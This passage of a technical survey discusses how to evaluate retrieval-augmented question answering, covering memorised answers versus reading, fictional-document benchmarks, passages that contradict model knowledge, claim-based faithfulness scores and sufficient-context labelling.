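On TriviaQA, three of the six models scored higher without the passage, and only the smallest Llama scored much lower. GPT-4o scored 86.8% with the passages and 93.0% without them, so a team that saw only the first score would have learned very little about how well it reads. On RepLiQA, all six models depended heavily on the document.

The drop from TriviaQA to RepLiQA is weaker evidence about memory than these closed-book results, because the two tests also differ in other ways. TriviaQA's reference answers are usually a name or a short phrase, while many of RepLiQA's are whole sentences, and a reply is less likely to contain every word of a sentence. The drop also depends on the score used. Four of the 16 models did better on RepLiQA than on TriviaQA by token F1, which penalises extra words. Claude 3 Haiku rose from 33.6 on TriviaQA to 46.9 on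 RepLiQA, because its long replies were heavily penalised against TriviaQA's short references.

RepLiQA's closed-book scores were also above zero, although exact match was below 1% for all six models. GPT-3.5 Turbo got much of its 34.7% recall by writing long, plausible guesses. One question asks what a fictional Dr. Moreno noted about lack of sleep and mental health. Without the document, the model replied that lack of sleep raises the risk of disorders such as depression and anxiety, which is nearly word for word the reference answer. Another asks what the Banshee is said to be an omen of, and the answer, death, comes from real folklore. If the writers invented only the names, a model can still guess the rest. Some writers may also have used a chatbot despite instructions not to, since 25 documents end with a note saying that the conclusion has been left out at the user's request.

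### Larger models and changed rankings

On closed-book TriviaQA, the larger model beat the smaller one in each of the three families in the table. Monteiro and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to memorisation, since a larger model can store more facts. With passages supplied, moving from Llama 3 8B to 70B added 16 points of recall on TriviaQA but less than 2 on RepLiQA. Memorised public facts helped little on RepLiQA, and the larger model's other abilities added little to its score.

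By recall, Claude 3 Sonnet ranked 15th of the 16 models on TriviaQA and second on RepLiQA, while Command R+ fell from eighth to last. A company choosing a model to read its own documents would have chosen differently depending on which test it used.

Monteiro and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 is likely to outperform GPT-4 when the documents are private. This depends on scoring by recall, which can be high for a rambling reply that contains the right words. GPT-4o had a token F1 of 61.9 on RepLiQA, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 33.3. The results support the narrower conclusion that a larger model's lead shrinks when it cannot answer from memory.

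All 18 models date from 2024 or earlier. Researchers still use RepLiQA's documents, usually for other purposes. *Citation Failure* (2025) places the answer paragraph among 19 others to study how models cite evidence, and *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) uses 6,888 of the questions to test RAG systems. Results for newer models come mainly from tests that deal with memory in other ways.

### Changing the answer in the document

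Tan and colleagues' Placeholder-RAG-Benchmark directly tests whether a model's answer changes when the document does. It starts from facts about well-known entities, each stored as an entity, a relation and a value. A language model writes a document around each fact, leaving the value blank, and a program fills the blank with different values of the same type. In the main experiments, each question was run with three values and nine distractor documents, and the scores were averaged.

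Qwen2.5 models, regardless of size, answered about 30% of the questions correctly for some values and incorrectly for others. A test with one value per question would have marked those questions right or wrong depending on which value it used. RepLiQA has this weakness because each of its questions has only one version of the document.

Gemini 2.5 Pro led on the English questions with 84.9%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 83.0%. At finding one fact among distractors, the smaller Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 92.0% and GPT-4o 81.6%. Tan and colleagues explain that smaller models tend to copy the text word for word, while larger ones paraphrase and sometimes drop a detail, such as the day from a date. The larger models were clearly better at combining facts from several documents and at reasoning from them. On the Chinese questions, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5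 scored 26.9% on reasoning and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 44.1%. RepLiQA's questions mostly need one paragraph, so RepLiQA would show little of the larger models' advantage.

Because the entities are real and often famous, a changed value can contradict what the model remembers, and a wrong answer may come from the model relying on memory instead of the document. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces every name and number in a document, so no real entities remain. An AI agent invents names and checks that they don't exist on Wikipedia or the web, and a solver picks numbers and dates that keep the document consistent. Each real document gets ten fictitious versions with the same structure. Comparing these versions with the original is cleaner than comparing TriviaQA with RepLiQA, which also differ in answer length and document style.

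### Fictional companies and small samples

LIT-RAGBench, Itai and colleagues' test about invented companies, has results for GPT-5 and other models from 2025. Two native Japanese speakers reviewed every item, partly to check that a model could not answer it from memory alone. A typical question asks which research theme a fictional firm won funding for. To answer it, a model must link a partnership in one document to a merged table cell in another.

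GPT-5 did best, with 136 of 156 marks (87.2%) in Japanese, and the best open model, a version of Qwen3, got 134. There are more marks than questions because a question that tests two skills counts once under each. The sample is small, and smaller than its 114 questions suggest. Only 54 can be answered from the documents, another 54 are the same questions with the evidence removed, and the last six have evidence edited to be contradictory or cut short. The category for combining several documents has 12 questions, so one answer moves that score by more than eight points. Itai and colleagues name the small sample as a main limitation. They also used GPT-5 to help write the documents, which may have made them slightly easier for GPT-5 to read.

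Collections of invented documents can be larger if a model writes the questions. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) uses 1,500 documents about 100 fictional events, and closed-book accuracy on its questions is between 1% and 3%. But the study removed 959 of the 7,500 questions because a strong reader given the source document still couldn't produce the reference answer. If those questions had stayed in the test, they would have counted as reading failures.

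### Why subtraction can mislead

A team that must use public passages can run a closed-book baseline alongside its main test. *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA* (Alushi, Strich and colleagues, 2026) does this with Llama 3 8B on eight sets of conversational questions. On TopiOCQA, whose conversations keep changing topic, F1 was 34.2 with no passages, 59.0 with the gold passages and 33.9 with a basic RAG system. On QuAC, a set of conversations about Wikipedia articles, the scores were 19.0, 38.0 and 25.4. Retrieval added 6.4 points on QuAC and nothing on TopiOCQA, where the retriever rarely ranked the right passage near the top. Without the closed-book scores, the RAG system would appear to do better on TopiOCQA.

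It is tempting to go one step further and subtract the closed-book score, treating the difference as the model's reading ability. Suppose two models take the same 100-question test:

| | Right, closed-book | Right, with passage | Difference | Right with passage, among questions missed closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 90 | 30 | 30 to 40 out of 40 |
| Model B | 20 | 80 | 60 | 60 to 80 out of 80 |

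These figures don't show which model reads unfamiliar text better, although subtraction makes B look twice as good as A. A had only 40 questions left on which a passage could help. If it kept all 60 of its remembered answers, it got 30 of those 40 from the passage, or 75%. If the passage led it to answer 10 of the remembered questions wrong, it got all 40. The same reasoning puts B between 75% and 100%. The difference between the two scores can even be negative. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA it is 86.8 − 93.0 = −6.2, which makes no sense as a measure of reading.

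Keeping the result for each question solves part of the problem, because the team can then score each model on the questions it missed closed-book. But A and B would still be scored on different questions, and A's 40 are probably more obscure than B's 80, so a fair comparison uses only the questions that both missed. Even then, a lucky guess in the closed-book run removes a question that the model didn't know.

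### When memory helps the user

For public facts, a user may reasonably not care whether a correct answer came from the passage or from memory. Monteiro and colleagues give the example of asking who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which a model can answer correctly whether or not the search worked. In the formula for a whole system's accuracy, such memory raises P(correct given insufficient), so a test that excluded it would underrate the system.

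Their other example is a company's parental leave policy. No model can remember a policy that has never been public, and one that guesses from typical policies may give a plausible but wrong answer. Any part of a reading score that came from memory won't carry over to a system that serves private documents, so a test built on invented documents is the better guide. For a system that serves public facts, a test built on public documents is closer to real use, provided the facts haven't changed since the model was trained.

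### Search agents that check what they already know

Models can also answer questions in end-to-end tests from memory, and evidence from these tests also shows that a model may fail to use its memory when a search goes badly. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) studied search agents, which are language models that browse the web over many steps before answering. Much of the paper concerns BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions meant to require long browsing. Without any tools, the model MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of these questions in at least one of four attempts.

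The study then used a version of the test with a fixed collection of documents and removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. Agents could still search, but the average score over six models fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models had produced many of the answers from memory, but gave different answers or none after a fruitless search. This is partly desirable, since many RAG developers want a system that won't give an answer it can't support. But a model's closed-book score can't be taken as its accuracy when retrieval fails.

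The study also traced where each search query came from. For every model, more than half the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. That alone proves little, since people also search on hunches. It is more worrying that when a search did return supporting evidence, the four models for which the study gives figures used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. A reading test that supplies the gold passage with a single question would not detect this failure.

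To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each depending on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. They drew on sources such as earthquake records, sports results and software vulnerability reports, and left out widely covered events. Every model they tested scored below 2% without tools. With tools, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar times, which suggests that the new questions are not simply harder.

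Some rankings changed sharply. DeepSeek v3.2 was last on BrowseComp with 51.4% but scored 37.6% on the new questions, ahead of GLM 5.1, which fell from 68.0% to 33.9%. Still, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.74, where 1 would mean identical order, and the four closed commercial models took the top four places on the new test after holding four of the top five on BrowseComp. The study's conclusion that older rankings no longer reliably predict performance is therefore too strong.

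*LiveBrowseComp* also measures the benefit of tools by subtracting the score without them from the score with them, which causes the distortion described above. On BrowseComp, tools added 28.5 points for MiniMax M2.5 and 49.4 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But MiniMax had only 55.5 points left to gain and DeepSeek had 79.6, so they gained 51% and 62% of what was available, a much smaller difference. The new questions will also lose their protection against answers from memory. The researchers built the test in about May 2026, so its newest facts are already more than six months old, and models trained since then may know them.

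## Passages that contradict what the model knows

Test passages about invented companies and people keep a model from answering from memory, but a deployed RAG system also retrieves documents about things the model learned in training. Sometimes a document contradicts what the model learned. The document may be newer than the training data, or it may be wrong. The test writer must decide which answer counts as correct, and that decision changes what the score measures.

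### Faithful, correct, both or neither

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, use the question of whom the United States fought in the First World War. The original passage has the country declaring war on Germany on April 6, 1917. In the altered copy, Taiwan takes Germany's place. With these two passages there is an example of every combination of faithful and correct:

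| Country in the passage | Reply | Faithful? | Correct? | Mark in a reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Germany | yes | yes | 1 |
| Taiwan | Taiwan | yes | no | 1 |
| Taiwan | Germany | no | yes | 0 |
| Germany | Japan | no | no | 0 |

An ordinary reading test supplies only true passages that answer the question, so a reply is either faithful to the passage and correct, like "Germany", or neither, like "Japan". The score doesn't measure what the model would do if the passage contradicted its memory. A test with altered passages usually takes the altered answer as its reference, so it distinguishes "Taiwan", the altered answer, from "Germany", the true one. But it gives zero to both "Germany" and "Japan", even though "Japan" is neither true nor in the text.

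In this table, "faithful" means only that the text supports the reply, so "Germany" counts as faithful whether the model remembered it or copied it from the passage. A score based only on the passage and the reply cannot distinguish these cases.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A single mark is too coarse for longer replies. The usual faithfulness score, used in the open-source evaluation toolkit Ragas, is the fraction of the answer's claims that the passage supports. Suppose a model receives the original passage and replies: "The United States fought Germany. It entered the war in April 1917. President Wilson had asked Congress for the declaration."

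1. A language model splits the reply into claims. Here there are three.
2. An LLM judge checks each claim against the passage. The passage supports the claims about Germany and April 1917. It doesn't mention Wilson, so the judge marks that claim unsupported, although it is true.
3. The score is 2/3, or 0.67.

With the Taiwan passage, the same reply would score 1/3, since the passage supports only the date. A reply that the United States fought Taiwan and entered the war in April 1917 would score 2/2, because the formula does not account for whether the passage is true.

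The score also doesn't measure whether the reply answers the question. "The United States entered the war in April 1917" scores 1.0 even though it names no enemy. "I don't know" contains no claims, so its score is 0/0 and the evaluator has to choose a convention for it. A true but unsupported detail lowers the score as much as a contradiction of the passage, though a user would mind the contradiction far more.

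Evaluators apply the same idea to units of different sizes. *Luna* (2024) describes a small model that checks a reply for unsupported text token by token (a token is a word or part of one), using a definition of support that the paper equates with the one in Ragas. A judge prompt in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) fails a whole answer if it contains any information beyond the context. The reply about Wilson would score 0.67 on the claim-based measure and fail under that prompt.

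### Swapping the answer in the passage

Longpre and colleagues automated swaps like the one from Germany to Taiwan. They took questions from Natural Questions and from NewsQA, a set based on news articles, and kept those whose answers were people, places, organizations, dates or numbers. A program replaced every mention of the answer in the gold passage with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. The swaps damaged some passages. When the researchers read a sample, they picked out the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages and 91% of the originals.

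They kept only questions that the reader had answered correctly from the original passage. Their main measure was the memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of replies that still give the original answer, and p_s is the share that give the substitute. If a reader gives the original 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/70, or 0.29, because it leaves out the 30 other replies. Such replies were common, and some were strange. When the altered passage translated "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile", a reader answered "the oiled bird".

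The readers were versions of T5, a text-generating model, fine-tuned on one of the two datasets. The version trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. Larger versions relied more on memorized answers. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from under 15% with 60 million parameters to at least 50% with 11 billion. A reader that could only copy from the passage, like the one in DrQA, almost never gave the original answer, but at least 15% of the time it gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute.

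Training removed most of the model's habit of answering from memory. Longpre and colleagues added altered passages equal to a quarter of the training set, and the memorization ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Exact match on ordinary passages with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, so learning to rely on the text also helped on unaltered passages.

By 2024, large language models were more likely to repeat a false answer from a document than to ignore it. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six of them on 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. Each question came with a document in which the researchers had altered the answer by varying amounts. Numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, years moved by up to a century, and names became slightly or comically different. Each model also answered without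 the document, which showed its answer from memory. The table covers the cases in which either the document or the model's memory was right, but not both.

| Model | Followed a true document when its memory was wrong | Followed a false document when its memory was right | Kept its right answer against a false document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% | 43.6% |
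| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% | 32.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3 | 79.3% | 52.9% | 20.8% |

Among the 2024 models tested, GPT-4o and Claude Opus were equally good at using a true document, but GPT-4o replaced a right answer with a false one from the document about twice as often. Models followed a false document less often when its value was further from their own answer, and when they had been more confident in that answer before seeing the document. For example, one question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It accepted 30 mg and 45 mg when the document gave those figures, but when the document gave 300 mg it went back to its wrong answer of 20 mg.

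*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) includes a task that marks a model correct when it gives the wrong answer supported by a false document. For about 1,000 grade-school science questions, the researchers had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option, such as that wood is magnetic. The prompt told the tested model to use only the information in the context. They tested 18 models on this and two other tasks, and concluded that larger models such as GPT-4o were not necessarily more faithful to the context than smaller ones.

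Newer models still have trouble with altered text. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 open models on pairs of passages. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly from the full passage and declined to answer once the key information was missing. All 39 did worse when the passages contained altered facts. Gemma 4 31B fell from 70.7% to 34.8%. Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning switched on, the best model on the altered passages, fell from 79.9% to 48.2%.

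Gemma chose correctly between answering and declining almost as often as before, on 69.7% of the altered pairs compared with 75.7% of the originals. Most of its drop in performance therefore came from answers that didn't match the altered passage, presumably because it answered from memory. Other models declined to answer more often. Qwen3 8B with reasoning off declined on 13.9% of the original full passages and 45.8% of the altered ones. An ordinary reading test uses only true passages, so it would have missed both effects.

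### Clinical guidelines and Reddit posts

Real retrieval errors look different from the swapped entities used in clean experiments. *CARE-RAG* (Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues, 2025) used guidelines for Written Exposure Therapy, a brief treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The researchers wrote 33 questions and asked each under three conditions, making 99 test items. In the "right" condition, the model got three passages that supported the answer. In the "noisy" condition, the researchers mixed in distractors found by searching with misleading variants of the question. In the "wrong" condition, they replaced the supporting passages with plausible ones from elsewhere in the guidelines.

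The design fits the problem well, but the published scores aren't broken down by condition, so they don't show how much a wrong passage lowered accuracy. Thirteen of the 18 models scored 100% on multiple choice. Every multiple-choice score is a multiple of 1/18, as if each of the 18 questions had been counted once instead of once per condition. Three models scored 87.5% on the yes/no questions, which is impossible with ten questions or thirty answers, so the models can't all have answered the same set.

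Potluri and colleagues also had an LLM judge rate faithfulness, or how well the context supported each model's reasoning, from 0 to 1. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek R1 scored 0.88, above Claude Opus 4.1's 0.84, but answered 22% of the multiple-choice questions and none of the yes/no questions correctly. Either its reasoning followed the text to wrong conclusions or the grader couldn't parse its answers. Either way, the faithfulness rating would have misled anyone who read it as a sign of quality.

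Two clinicians reviewed the replies and found the errors concentrated in gray areas. Many models approved of giving patients feedback on their writing in the first session. Therapists typically don't comment on the content at that point, though they may mention how long the patient wrote or whether the handwriting was legible.

The "wrong" passages in *CARE-RAG* were irrelevant but mostly not false. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead uses text that people wrote to persuade. Its benchmark, RAGuard, contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with true-or-false verdicts from the fact-checking organization PolitiFact, and 16,331 Reddit posts as evidence. The researchers gave GPT-4 each post on its own and asked it to judge the claim. They labeled the post supporting if GPT-4 reached the right verdict, misleading if it reached the wrong one, and unrelated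 if it found the post irrelevant. About 16% were supporting, 11% misleading and the rest unrelated.

They then tested eight models. The table gives accuracy for five of them, with no documents, with the one or five posts that a search returned, and with only posts labeled misleading.

| Model | No documents | One post | Five posts | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
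| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 26.9% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so models that saw only misleading posts did worse than chance, even though the prompt warned them that the context might be wrong. These scores exaggerate the danger because the researchers chose posts that had misled GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with most of GPT-4's labels, which makes the labels less arbitrary but doesn't remove the selection bias.

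The two search columns are fairer. All eight models did worse with retrieved posts than with none, losing 1 to 5 points when given a single post. But the collection held only Reddit posts, and just 36% of the claims had any supporting post in it. A search over news archives or official statistics might well have helped. In a small comparison on 64 claims, two people with little political knowledge became more accurate after reading the posts, while two experts stayed about as accurate.

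### Asking for the answer and the evidence

These studies infer from the final answer which source a model relied on. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, whose main subject is what retrieval misses, also required models to point to their evidence. They numbered every line of the input, and the model had to return an answer together with the lines it rested on. Each reply gets three marks:

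- Ans is 1 if the answer is right.
- Evid is 1 if the reply cites the required lines.
- Ans+Evid, the joint score, is 1 only if both of the others are 1.

The joint score can't be higher than answer accuracy, and the difference between them is the share of questions answered correctly but with missing or wrong evidence.

In the contradiction experiment, two sentences are hidden in 10,000 to a million characters of text from books. One, in the middle, introduces a character called Stuart who has been vegan for years. The other, elsewhere in the text, explains that brandade is a fish dish made with salted cod. The question is which character can't eat brandade. In the contradictory version, the second sentence clashes with common knowledge by describing falafel as chickpeas mixed with minced lamb, so according to the text a vegan can't eat it. The prompt requires the model to reason from the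 context only, so the model has to accept that description.

| Model | Consistent: Ans | Consistent: Ans+Evid | Contradictory: Ans | Contradictory: Ans+Evid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average across models | 76.2% | 49.9% | 69.2% | 44.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 79% | 73% | 72% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 12% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

Passages that contradicted what the model knew lowered both scores. On average, the gap between the scores narrowed slightly, from 26.3 points to 25.2, although Banerjee and colleagues' abstract describes it as widening. The gap shrank from 6 points to 2 for GLM-5.2 and from 20 to 3 for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B's smaller gap is not an improvement, because the model answered only 8% of questions correctly, so its gap could not exceed 8 points.

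Under contradiction, the gap between answer accuracy and the joint score widened for some models. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that lost no answer accuracy, but its joint score fell, so more of its right answers lacked proper evidence. GPT-4.1's joint score fell by about 13 points, more than its answer accuracy did. The gap narrowed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lost about 16 points of answer accuracy and clearly less on the joint score. On average, about a third of right answers came without the full evidence, whether or not the text contradicted what the models knew.

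A correct citation doesn't prove that the model used the passage. In the brandade question, a model that learned in training that brandade contains fish needs only the sentence about Stuart to answer. It can then cite the brandade sentence because it fits the answer. Banerjee and colleagues warn that a citation doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning. The falafel version gives stronger evidence that the model used the passage, because nothing it learned in training would suggest that vegans avoid falafel. Even there, it might name Stuart only because he is the character whose diet the text mentions.

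A missing citation is just as hard to interpret. When given two consistent sentences, Sonnet 4.5 cited the one about the person 64.6% of the time and the one about the food 21.4% of the time. It may have overlooked the sentence about the food or not needed it.

A more direct test is to edit the cited line and ask again. If changing "Stuart" to "Yuki" in the line also changes the reply to "Yuki", the model used that line. Longpre and colleagues' swaps work this way, as do the changing values in Tan and colleagues' benchmark, and neither requires the model to explain its answer. Asking for citations can change the answers. On texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, it raised the accuracy of the Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points but did not improve GPT-OSS-120B's. A team whose product won't show citations should therefore run its reading test without asking for them.

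### Whether a reader should believe its documents

Ming and colleagues want a reader that sticks to the supplied text even when the text is false. They argue that ungrounded answers erode trust, especially in healthcare, finance and law. Longpre and colleagues add that a reader that relies on its memory instead of the text can't keep up with changing facts, and that its answers are harder to trace. On this view, whoever maintains the collection is responsible for the accuracy of the documents.

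Wu and colleagues hold that models "should not blindly repeat information presented in context". They point to reports that Google's AI summaries had told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably after retrieving satirical or mistaken pages. A model tested on RAGuard is likewise expected to reach the true verdict despite misleading evidence. Even Longpre and colleagues suggested that readers that keep their original answers might be partly robust to planted misinformation. When they replaced a number or date with an entity of another kind, such as a place name, the reader kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

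When a document is false, a single reading score can't measure both how often a model follows the document and how often it answers correctly. In Wu and colleagues' results for false documents, GPT-4o would score 60.8% and Claude Opus 31.3% if the document's answer were the reference, as it is for Ming and colleagues. If the truth were the reference, the same replies would score 32.7% and 58.5%, reversing the ranking. With true documents the two models score 90.3% and 90.1%, so a buyer would not see this difference in an ordinary reading test.

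How strongly a model should resist documents that contradict it depends on how often the documents are wrong. Wu and colleagues tried a correction that compares the model's confidence in its answer with and without the document, adjusts for the different scales, and keeps the answer with the higher confidence. They gave equal weight to conflicts in which the document was false and conflicts in which the model's own answer was wrong. For GPT-4o, the correction cut the cases where the model wrongly followed the document from 30.4% to 10.7% of the total, but raised the cases where it wrongly kept its own answer from 2.1% to 8.5%.

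The correction reduced GPT-4o's errors by 19.7 points when the document was false, but increased them by 6.4 points when the document was true. If w is the share of conflicts in which the document is the false one, the correction breaks even when 19.7 × w = 6.4 × (1 − w), or w of about 25%. Below that share, GPT-4o makes fewer of these errors if it follows the document.

A company's leave policy, a contract or a product manual is usually well below that line, because the document is the authority on its own contents. These uses need a reader that follows its documents, which is what a reading test with altered passages measures. Open web search, fact-checking and medical questions answered from uncurated pages need a reader that can reject a passage that contradicts what it knows, and the same test would penalize that behavior. Developers can also use the prompt to change how closely a model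 follows its documents. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 to use its reasonable judgment, it followed the document less than when they told it to adhere strictly to the text.

Some conflicts call for neither behavior. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) collected the top ten Google results for each of its queries and had people label how the results disagreed, distinguishing, for example, conflicting opinions from complementary information. A reader that picks either side of a disagreement between opinions serves the user badly.

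*FaithEval* includes 1,500 questions, each paired with two documents that disagree, for example about the tiger's name in *Life of Pi*. The expected reply is "conflict". *Thomson* (2026), which describes a model tested for legal work, uses this task and *FaithEval*'s task on missing information, but not its task on false science. It notes that lawyers need a model to detect contradictions in noisy retrieval.

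Short reference answers work poorly for scoring replies that point out a conflict between the document and what the model knows. Suppose a hospital's document contains an altered olanzapine dose, and the model replies that the document gives 45 mg but the usual maximum is 30 mg. This is probably the most useful reply for a nurse. Whichever number is the reference answer, the reply scores zero on exact match and full marks on answer inclusion.

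## The sufficient context study and passages without the answer

In most of the conflict tests, the passage contained an answer, whether true or false. A retriever often returns passages that contain no answer, and then the best reply is usually to say so, which an ordinary reading test never requires.

### Unanswerable questions in SQuAD

Two years after SQuAD's release, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) argued in *Know What You Don't Know* that guaranteeing an answer in every paragraph lets a reader pick the phrase that best fits the question without checking that the text supports it. To fix this, they had crowdworkers write 53,775 questions that the paragraphs couldn't answer, and combined them with the old questions as SQuAD 2.0. Each new question had to refer to things in its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, a paragraph on wildlife laws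 mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give, and the eagle act is the plausible wrong answer.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reader scores 1 for declining an unanswerable question and 0 for any other reply. Since 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions are unanswerable, a program that always declined would score 48.9. The best of three model designs reached an F1 of 85.8 on the original SQuAD and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the decoy answers in the passages.

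Handwritten unanswerable questions were much harder than artificial ones. When Rajpurkar and colleagues made unanswerable items by pairing questions with other paragraphs from the same article, the best F1 was 83.0, compared with 67.6 on the handwritten ones. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) shows that artificial items can be easy to detect by counting how many of a question's words appear in the passage. This count ranked an answerable question above an unrelated one 99.3% of the time, but above a handwritten unanswerable one only 57.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

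SQuAD 2.0 could therefore test whether a reader checks that the text supports its answer, but not how it copes with failed retrieval. Its writers kept the paragraph and changed the question, whereas in a RAG system the question stays the same and the retriever returns several chunks, each perhaps partly relevant. The dataset's makers also chose the share of unanswerable questions. The models declined whenever their estimated probability of "no answer" passed a threshold, which the researchers tuned on questions with a similar mix. A threshold that suits a test where half the questions are unanswerable may make a system decline far too often if its search fails only one time in ten. Readers in 2018 also copied their answers from the paragraph. A current model might remember what the whale treaty was called, and SQuAD 2.0 would count that correct answer as an error.

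### What counts as enough text

Joren and colleagues at Google asked the same question about text found by a search or supplied with a benchmark. They call the text sufficient if some plausible answer follows from it. Two of the researchers, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), give an example in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*. The question is which laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error is named after. A passage placing room 404 at CERN is sufficient. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server can't find the page is on the right subject but insufficient.

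Older checks test for entailment, meaning whether the passage supports the reference answer A as the answer to the question. Sufficiency only requires that the passage support some answer A′. A passage that entails the reference answer is therefore always sufficient, but a sufficient passage may not entail the reference answer. For example, if two people share a name, the passage may answer the question for one of them while the reference answer concerns the other.

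The definition of sufficient context is strict about inference. A passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born unless it adds that all her children were born there. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. A model that answered "France" from "Ali lives in Paris" alone would probably be right, and its answer would be counted as correct despite the insufficient context.

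Joren and colleagues used a language model to apply the definition at scale and compared its ratings with human labels on 115 difficult question-and-passage pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the labels 93.0% of the time when given instructions and one worked example, and 87.0% of the time without the example. Checking whether the reference answer appeared in the text agreed 80.9% of the time, but this method requires a reference answer. With the example, the model made eight mistakes in 115, so its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 13%. Most of the study's later results depend on its labels.

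The rater found that many standard test items lack the information needed to answer the question. On FreshQA, which pairs questions whose answers change over time with hand-picked web pages, 77.4% of items had sufficient context. On HotPotQA, with five retrieved passages per question, 44% did. MuSiQue provides 20 passages per question, and answering requires combining two to four facts. The study used only the questions that MuSiQue's makers consider answerable, but just 44.6% had sufficient context. Raising the limit on context length from 6,000 tokens to 10,000 made almost no difference, so truncation doesn't explain the low figure. The rater may be stricter than MuSiQue's makers were, but a team that treats those passages as gold passages may be giving its reader incomplete evidence on about half the questions.

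### Accuracy with and without sufficient text

The study then split each model's accuracy by the rater's label. An LLM judge graded the answers.

| Model | FreshQA, sufficient | FreshQA, insufficient | MuSiQue, sufficient | MuSiQue, insufficient | HotPotQA, sufficient | HotPotQA, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% | 41.2% | 83.4% | 49.5% | 67.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 44.1% | 83.4% | 61.4% | 71.9% | 59.5% |
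| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% | 33.3% | 74.0% | 40.4% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5% | 6.9% | 23.3% | 10.1% | 64.1% | 37.9% |

The formula for a whole system's accuracy combines the model's accuracy when the text is sufficient with its accuracy when the text is insufficient. On MuSiQue, Gemini and GPT-4o are both 83.4% accurate when the text is sufficient, so they would score the same on a reading test with complete evidence. When the text is insufficient, GPT-4o scores 12 points higher. Weighted by the shares of sufficient and insufficient items, overall accuracy is 71.2% for GPT-4o and 64.6% for Gemini.

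Even with sufficient text, the three larger models failed to give the right answer 11% to 33% of the time. In some cases, a model failed to combine facts or do arithmetic. In others, the passage contradicted the reference answer, so a model that followed the text counted as wrong.

Correct answers are harder to explain when the text is insufficient. Joren and colleagues found that the large models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time in such cases. They sorted examples by hand and found several causes. A guesser has a 50% chance on a yes-or-no question, and similar odds on a question about which of two bands has more members. Sometimes the passage supplies part of the answer and the model adds a remembered fact, such as which role an actress played in a sitcom. Sometimes a model guesses the intended meaning of an ambiguous question, or the rater or judge makes a mistake. The researchers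 think knowledge from training explains most of the cases, since the models answered many of these questions without any passages. But they also found correct answers after removing the questions that a model could answer closed-book.

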